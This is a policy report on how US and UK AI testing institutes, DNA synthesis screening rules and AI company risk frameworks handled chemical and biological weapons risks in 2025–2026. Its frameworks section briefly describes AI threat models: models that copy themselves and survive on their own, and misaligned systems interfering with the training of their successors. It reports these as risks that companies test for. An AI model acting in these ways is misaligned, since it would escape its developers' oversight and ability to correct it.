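In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes but told them to keep studying biological and chemical weapons. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias and little else. The American institute kept its mandate to test models, but President Trump's administration cut the White House staff who worked on biological threats and left the rules on buying synthetic DNA unsettled for 18 months.

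### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study, ahead of cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

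Of the two subjects Kyle ruled out, bias and freedom of speech, only bias had been in the institute's original plans. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, DSIT planned to test AI's effects on society, including psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, democracy, biased answers and systemic discrimination. It also planned to test for abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, and this work continued under the new name. UK AISI lists autonomy, control and alignment (whether an AI system behaves as intended) among its research areas, along with AI's influence on people and the resilience of society.

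Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Although the new name omitted the word "safety", Kyle remained concerned about uncontrolled AI, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

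Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements were accurate about weapons, which the institute had tested for since its first months, but not about bias, which Kyle's department was now addressing through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge.

In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement, Kyle also gave an economic reason, saying that the prosperity the government hoped for from AI was impossible unless it could mitigate the risks. On the day of the renaming, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, to explore how Claude could improve public services.

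Later events mostly support Kyle's claim of continuity on weapons. Ten months after the change, the institute published its trial of novices planning virology work, and in October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. Britain had also had a general Biological Security Strategy since 2023, so its interest in biosecurity did not depend on AI policy. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* of July 2026 quotes the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute, which had called the strategy an important step but said it needed "sustained attention on implementation". In the same digest, the commentator Al Mauroni called the strategy solid and wished the United States had the courage to do something similar.

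### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would remain within NIST and, like its predecessor, make voluntary testing agreements with developers. It would also lead unclassified tests and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

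In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden had also asked the institute to test for harmful autonomous behaviour. Lutnick did not mention this, but he introduced his list of risks with "such as", so CAISI could continue the testing. The word "demonstrable" is awkward in a testing mandate, because an institute runs tests partly to find out whether a suspected danger is real. An official could use the word to exclude any risk that nobody had yet measured.

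Most of the new duties concerned other countries. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that standards would no longer limit innovators and that commercial AI would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The old institute had never had the power to limit anyone. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description was fair for the institute's work on weapons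 but left out the new emphasis on foreign rivals.

| | United Kingdom, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons named | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Other work kept | Cyberattacks, safeguards, loss of control | Cyberattacks, voluntary agreements with developers |
| Dropped or no longer named | Bias and discrimination | Harmful autonomous behaviour |
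| Added or given more weight | Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | Adversaries' AI systems, foreign influence, opposition to foreign regulation |
| Minister's main reason | Protecting the public so that AI can bring growth | Ending limits on innovators while protecting national security |

### Why weapons survived the change of language

Critics of "AI safety" within the Trump administration objected mainly to regulation and to what they saw as control of political speech. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires no judgement about political speech and can be voluntary. CSIS observed that even Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a longstanding opponent of AI regulation, accepted that biological weapons deserved special attention.

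Biosecurity groups also adapted their arguments to the new government. When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommended that "AISI or its equivalent" develop biological tests, evidently allowing for the institute's replacement. The center also asked the administration to keep the DNA-screening framework and to pay for biological data, computing power and training. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argued that American leadership abroad on AI safety and DNA screening would let American AI developers and DNA sellers compete on equal terms. The resulting plan included both testing and screening, though this doesn't show that the submissions influenced it.

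In its 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, Trump's first administration promised to impede the misuse of life sciences. In his second term, Trump took up the issue of gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities), which had become a political cause on the American right after COVID-19. His May 2025 order on biological research led to a new policy on high-risk experiments in July 2026.

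The administration's new research policy addresses only some of the risks from AI in biology. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers plans to create or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models that could design new agents, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern. If an American laboratory trained a model that could propose more transmissible viruses, the policy would normally apply only once researchers planned to make such a virus.

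Chemical weapons remained on the policy agenda largely because they were grouped with biological weapons. Lutnick named them and Kyle listed them first, but only biology had its own heading in the US AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### The AI Action Plan, item by item

In his first week back in office, Trump ordered a plan for American dominance in AI, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. Two of its sections deal directly with weapons, one on national security tests of frontier models and the other titled "Invest in Biosecurity". In the biosecurity section, the White House wrote that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens".

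The main source for checking what followed is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audits public records up to 27 August 2026. The table also includes the November DNA policy.

| Recommendation | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks, together with developers and agencies expert in weapons and cyber | CAISI publishes evaluations, but there is no public record of how agencies use them |
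| Assess adversaries' AI systems for abilities, backdoors and foreign influence | CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's institute, the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 |
| Recruit leading AI researchers to NIST, CAISI and other agencies | The administration proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI |
| Build national security tests and keep them up to date (listed under both headings) | Partly visible in the same evaluations |
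| Make institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce this | Policy issued on 5 November 2026; NIST has to supply the standards |
| Have the White House science office bring government and industry together on a way for DNA sellers to share data about suspicious customers | No public mechanism by 27 August 2026 |

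All three models the Wilson Center named come from Chinese companies, and the only subject it specified was cyber. These reports therefore show that CAISI was studying foreign systems, but little about its work on biology. CAISI may have run biological tests that it has not published, as Britain's institute did with Claude in 2024.

The most specific biological recommendation concerned DNA purchases. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* draws attention to the demand for enforcement. Under the 2024 framework, a seller could just attest that it followed the rules. That framework still applied when the Wilson Center finished its audit, and no replacement had appeared. The November policy meets much of the recommendation by requiring certified suppliers. It places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not on AI model developers.

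Without an exchange of customer information, a company still cannot see what a customer has ordered from another company, however well it screens its own orders. RAND hoped to close this gap by pooling warning signs.

The Wilson Center judged that agencies had produced a public result for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, had partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33. It found less public evidence on biosecurity than on other national security subjects, but acknowledged that some of the work might be secret.

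Senior officials also gave the subject little prominence when they described the plan. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office that was responsible for the screening policy, told the House science committee that the plan's three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Two months later the administration asked Congress for a national AI law. The Wilson Center's summary of the requests covers children, data centres, censorship, skills and state laws, and does not mention weapons.

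### White House staff and the standards agency's budget

Biden's White House biosecurity team, which had about 30 people when he left office, coordinated agencies with overlapping responsibilities and gave senior officials scientific advice. Panjabi, who led the work in 2023, recalled that when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because the team had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would be the signal to act, and records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

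Trump's administration cut the White House biosecurity team soon after he took office. At times, nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post report of 17 August 2026. The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and the National Security Council's health security unit. It broke up groups working on biological threats at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

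UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026) lists the staff the White House then relied on: a junior fellow without access to classified information, a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician. The fellow's lack of clearance was a handicap because governments keep the most worrying test results in this field secret.

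A former official, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the Post that the administration had "kneecapped" its ability to make lasting policy, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*. In early September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the lost capacity and update the national strategies.

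The White House replied that its commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". It said it had been developing policy for more than a year, pointed to the AI Action Plan, and called Biden's biosecurity policy limited. It did not answer the Post's questions about staffing.

Part of this defence was sound, because a small staff could still write rules. The administration had issued its research policy in July, and less than three months after the Post's report it published a DNA policy with a stronger check on suppliers than Biden's. But Trump had asked for the DNA policy by August 2025, and it came 15 months late. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still could not establish whether the administration had replaced the Biden-era policies on research and screening. Universities and DNA companies planning their compliance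 would have had the same difficulty.

The administration had begun some rebuilding before the criticism appeared. It reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August, Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. At the Pentagon, a former leader of the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine programme was working on AI for biological defence, and specialists were analysing billions of possible changes to antibodies against new coronaviruses. This work is substantial, but it would help mainly after a dangerous virus had appeared.

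OpenAI meanwhile briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risks. It had hosted more than 50 government experts at a biodefence meeting in July 2025, and it offered the administration Rosalind, a version of GPT made for such work. Officials had good reason to listen, because OpenAI knows its models better than any outsider does. But the White House had so few specialists of its own that officials were less able to question what OpenAI told them about its own product.

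The proposed budget cuts created a similar mismatch at NIST. CSIS pointed out that the administration wanted to cut both NIST and CAISI, although both were central to its Action Plan. Congress decides the final budgets, so the cuts may not happen. But the November policy added to NIST's work by requiring it to write the standards and test methods for screening suppliers and equipment. If NIST lacks the staff to do this well, certification will provide little assurance.

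The House held a hearing on biosecurity and AI in December 2025, but by mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed a law giving agencies broad powers over AI in biology. The administration's policies therefore rest on presidential authority and grant conditions, as Biden's did.

British policy was more continuous than American policy. Britain kept its testers, published new evidence and committed more money. The United States kept its description of the danger and CAISI's formal task, but for much of 2025 and 2026 it cut back the staff and rules for dealing with that danger or left them in doubt. By November 2026 it had restored some of what it had lost, most clearly on DNA orders.

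### The White House Accord and the dialogue with China

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. Panjabi described it as calling for companies to strengthen their internal controls on risks "including biosecurity", through monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. His summary does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

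Panjabi objected that the accord let companies choose the safeguards and decide when a risk was serious enough to act on. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had the same weakness, though they at least committed companies to publishing the point at which a risk became intolerable. Panjabi wanted governments to set these thresholds in advance and decide what action each would trigger, as his team had done with bird flu. For example, if an AI-generated sequence of concern reached a DNA seller or an automated laboratory, investigators would need watermarks and tracing tools to identify the design system that produced it. If AI greatly reduced the practical experience needed for dangerous work, officials would extend screening at DNA sellers, remote laboratories and makers of synthesis machines.

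Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals, and banned the accounts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged the United Nations Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons made by any means, so a new ban would add little unless it came with a way to detect violations.

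The United States also announced a dialogue on advanced AI with China on 25 September, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use the channel if a model helped someone attempt a biological attack, but agreeing to talk about AI incidents does not by itself commit either government to discuss CBRN weapons. The Belfer Center's team had asked for a formal dialogue with China specifically on reducing biological risks. China joined the 2024 Seoul discussions on a threshold for chemical and biological weapons but did not sign the result, so the two countries would still have to agree on what kind of assistance from a model should concern them.

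## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory that needs a gene can order it from a company, which builds the DNA from chemical units called nucleotides and posts it to the customer. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s private groups had written software to check orders, according to Epstein and colleagues. In 2009 manufacturers set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies (Quartz, 2026), screen orders voluntarily. The case for screening therefore long predates worries about chatbots, but AI gave governments a new reason to make it compulsory.

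### Why people who disagreed about AI could agree on DNA

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the companies that make genetic material as one of the few "chokepoints" between knowing about biology and being able to use it, because a digital design has to become genetic material before it can do harm. People who think chatbots add little to a search engine can still support checks on these companies' orders, since sending part of a dangerous virus to a stranger was risky before ChatGPT. People who expect AI to train novices have a more urgent reason to support the same checks.

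A screening law also avoids most of the disputes over SB 1047, because legislators do not have to decide whether a company may publish a model's weights or how much it must spend on testing. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, even presented screening as good for business in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

DNA manufacturers had a commercial reason to support compulsory screening. Ansa's chief executive, Gammack, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale. A competitor that skips the checks may win the customer, and a compulsory rule would remove that advantage. The rule could also favour established firms if compliance became expensive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory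 capture among the policy's risks.

The checks have four parts. Suppose a university team orders a gene from a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The seller's software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and flags it. Staff then check who is ordering the gene, where they work and why they want it. If the answers are satisfactory, the seller makes the DNA and keeps a record so that investigators could trace the DNA later. If not, the seller refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

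### The 2024 framework and its delayed replacement

In April 2024, the White House science office wrote a framework to carry out Biden's executive order. Under it, scientists could spend federal life-sciences money on synthetic DNA only if the seller followed the screening rules, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. The same condition applied to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Agencies began to write this condition into their paperwork. In November 2024, for example, the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* gave contracting officers a clause to use.

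Sellers had to check an order in stretches of 200 nucleotides but could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Stricter requirements were due on 13 October 2026.

Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the science office to revise or replace the framework by early August. That July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to write the rules into law. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening. The August deadline passed without a new policy.

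The delay left companies preparing for a standard that the government had promised to change. From 13 October 2026, the old framework expected them to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even ones that did not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do so, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had written to the head of the science office in June about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Ossoff, 2026). The old framework's replacement came on 5 November, about three weeks after the stricter standard was due to start.

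### The national policy of November 2026

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, still relies on conditions attached to federal funding, but sellers can no longer attest to their own compliance. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

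NIST has to write the standards for screening and customer checks, maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both the screening systems and the suppliers. Verified systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve.

The rules for benchtop machines go further than the 2024 rules. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This matters because a laboratory with its own synthesiser does not need to send each design to a seller.

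Violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, but they may be disproportionate if a single careless order puts a large research budget at risk. The White House is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027, more than two years after the original deadline for a replacement.

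The table compares both executive policies with S. 3741, the Senate bill that would cover private buyers too.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (November 2026) | S. 3741, as introduced (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those spending federal life-sciences funds | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | All buyers in the United States |
| Sequence check | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, with stricter rules due in October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Commerce Department would set the rules |
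| Proof of compliance | Sellers' own statements | Certification, with systems verified by NIST | Audits and tests at random intervals |
| Benchtop machines | Covered at the point of sale | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs | Makers and resellers must screen |
| Main penalty | Loss of eligible sales | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
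| How it could end | Executive decision | Executive decision | Act of Congress |

### Objections to the new policy

*Science* asked three specialists about NSTM-6, and a Chinese newspaper relayed their answers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). All three wanted more than the policy offered, though none opposed screening. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, whose SecureDNA Foundation supplies a screening system, said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse.

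Esvelt's main objection was that the policy covers only scientists with federal funding. This is a serious weakness, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy materials on a government grant. The policy would hinder such a person only if suppliers extended the same checks to all customers. Some probably will, since one procedure may be simpler to run than two, and Esvelt hoped the policy would encourage this. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nothing requires suppliers to do so, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

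He also thought the 50-nucleotide floor left some room for misuse. But shorter sequences are more likely to match harmless organisms by chance, so a lower floor would require sellers to investigate more innocent orders. The 50-nucleotide rule is a compromise between these two problems, and NIST's tests should show how well it works.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of benchtop machines already in use. The policy applies only to new machines, though it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old ones back. This gap should narrow as laboratories replace their equipment, but that may take years. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA without having it synthesised from scratch, so screening cannot cover every route to a dangerous pathogen. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

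Funding may be the most urgent concern. Endy warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of the money. Suppliers cannot get certified until NIST has verified a screening system. If the agency falls behind, the White House will have to postpone the deadline or leave funded scientists with few suppliers they can lawfully buy from. The missing guidance of October 2026 shows that this could easily happen. Esvelt also expected the policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

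H.R. 3029, a bill that has passed the House, would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for NIST's work on screening, according to BillTrack50. The Senate received it in July 2026. If it becomes law, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

Before NSTM-6 existed, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had proposed a wider rule in the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and for companies that sell the machines that make it. Earlier proposals such as the Securing Gene Synthesis Act had similar aims, but S. 3741 describes enforcement in more detail.

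Auditors would test companies at random intervals, and those that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. Sellers would need a way to share information about worrying orders without exposing customers' private data. This could address one company's inability to see what a customer has bought from another. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years.

The senators also tried to limit the burden on ordinary research. Companies could offer universities with good records a faster review and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. The bill would direct NIST to set up a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and ways of regulating them, and require a government-wide review of overlapping biosecurity powers.

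The Senate bill also has gaps. It covers sales to people in the United States but not American companies' exports. As introduced, it does not expressly require sellers to keep records, although auditors could hardly check past orders without them. Its maximum damages may be small compared with the funding a university could lose under NSTM-6.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives its purpose as improving "the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce". It is probably the bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk called "narrower" than Cotton's Senate bill. If so, the main difference is that the House bill concentrates on synthesis, while the Senate bill is also meant to reorganise biosecurity policy. A narrower bill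 may be easier to pass, but it would not resolve the confusion among federal agencies.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027. It would extend the duties to all resellers and to both domestic and foreign sales. It also wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, which NIST has said current tools might miss. Major American DNA companies support legislation that covers the whole market. A law would be harder for a later president to undo than NSTM-6, which the White House must review at least every four years.

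### California, Britain, Europe and China

According to Gammack, California's AB 1864 would impose similar screening duties within the state. He welcomed the attempt but preferred one national standard, because rules that varied by state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. The EU still had no such requirement in force in June 2026, when the German article *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen* appeared, although its AI Act already required developers to assess the biological risks of their most advanced models. The United States, by contrast, acted on DNA orders first. It places firm conditions on many purchases, while its federal arrangements for AI models are mostly voluntary.

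No American rule can cover the whole market. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers are in China, and wants screening on the agenda of the new talks between Washington and Beijing. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80 per cent of companies selling DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeats that goal. If ChinaTalk's figure is right, the industry cannot reach it unless some Chinese companies screen too. Hopkins argues that American rules could encourage this without a treaty, because foreign sellers would have to comply to keep their American customers.

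### Whether AI companies are moving the burden

Former White House officials, life scientists, and the heads of the leading AI companies and DNA manufacturers signed the June 2026 open letter to Congress (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). They warned that AI might "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barrier that had kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. They asked Congress to pass a law during its current session requiring both screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

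Josh Wentzel of FAI, one of the letter's organisers, told Fortune (2026) that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Although companies and experts agreed on it, Congress had not enacted it by mid-November.

The letter asked DNA sellers to accept a legal duty because of a danger that AI companies were helping to create. ChinaTalk considered it an advantage of the proposal that the burden would fall "primarily on synthesis providers rather than model developers". NSTM-6 also places the burden on sellers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not necessarily cover the makers of biological design tools. If AI also makes dangerous sequences harder to recognise, sellers and NIST will have to pay for better screening, and the policy will not require developers to contribute.

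The companies' other positions make it less likely that they wanted screening to replace rules on AI. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills and called for mandatory national rules on advanced AI. Two of the bills covered independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and a third covered children's use of companion chatbots. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* says the fourth would make AI models follow federal screening standards against biological threats. The article does not give the fourth bill's number. It may be AB 1864, but Gammack describes that bill as regulating DNA providers. The difference matters because a duty on AI models would leave part of the burden with companies like OpenAI.

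Anthropic proposed a two-part policy framework in June 2026. One part would require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. The other would prepare society for biological and cyber threats. Screening DNA orders fits into the second part, and Anthropic did not propose it as a substitute for the first.

These proposals are what the companies said they wanted, but legislators may pass only the part that burdens AI developers least. Screening DNA orders would not stop a chatbot from giving advice on nerve agents, or prevent a biological attack that needed no synthetic DNA. Cotton and Klobuchar's own bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy.

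## How emphasis moved among CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks

The leading AI companies each publish a framework that names the catastrophic risks they test for, sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. The companies revise these frameworks often and usually announce when a model reaches a threshold, so the revisions and announcements provide a dated record of their priorities. The first such announcements, in 2025, concerned chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 the most serious ones concerned cyberattacks, and companies and legislators paid more attention to AI systems that act without permission.

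### What the weapons thresholds measure

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks covered biological weapons from the start.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could rely on the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

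OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process using laboratory tools without human intervention. In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the test was whether a model could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties.

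OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These fixed baselines prevent a company from comparing each release only with the one before, which was a weakness of some marginal-risk arguments in 2024. They also make the thresholds easier to reach over time, because a model can count as dangerous even if several rivals already offer the same help.

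OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It also uses the results of those tests to rate models on the combined chemical and biological category. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might therefore be rated too low.

### How the lists of risks changed

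| Risk | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Under research | Threshold, as part of CBRN | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | No threshold | No threshold |
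| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | No threshold | No threshold |
| Autonomy | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; other forms under research | Threshold for automated AI research | Thresholds for misalignment and automated research |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* treated CBRN weapons as one category. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects that needed more research. It explained that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. These are good reasons for a company not to set its own nuclear threshold, but they leave measuring the nuclear risk to governments. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the 2024 version, gives a single threshold for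 all CBRN weapons, whereas the 2026 version names only chemical and biological ones. In practice, Anthropic kept a nuclear safeguard, the classifier it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

OpenAI dropped persuasion, such as using AI to manipulate voters, from its framework because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would address political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding "key risk areas". Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

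Legal requirements also kept some of these subjects in company frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice, and it covers cyberattacks, all four types of CBRN weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary framework, by contrast, leaves out persuasion and treats nuclear weapons as a subject for research. Anthropic also handles the statutory definitions in separate documents. Anyone who read only the voluntary frameworks would overestimate how far the companies had dropped these subjects.

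The treatment of autonomy changed most often. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards and would instead prompt further tests. It added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research. By 2026 it also had a threshold for misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in settings where they could do lasting damage. The first setting it considered was inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

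Anthropic has never set a threshold for cyberattacks comparable to the one for weapons. It still restricts cyber requests and tests its models' cyber skills, so the frameworks don't fully reflect what companies do.

At Anthropic, reaching a threshold also no longer leads automatically to a pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear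 lead.

### The thresholds that companies announced

| Date | Model | Announcement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards against CBRN misuse | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, before release | Possibly Critical in cyber | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the level |
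| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Formal designation |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached; safeguards for CB-1 remain | Company's judgement |

AI Safety Level (ASL) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. ASL-3 combines classifiers that block dangerous requests with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

A precautionary designation means that a company applies the safeguards for a threshold without having shown that the model reached it. Suppose a company decides that a score of 80 on a set of tests would indicate danger. A model scores 74, but the tests are imprecise and its true ability might correspond to anything from 64 to 84. The company can neither show nor rule out that the model has reached 80. If it waits for proof, it may release a dangerous model without the safeguards, but applying them now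 may block harmless requests for months.

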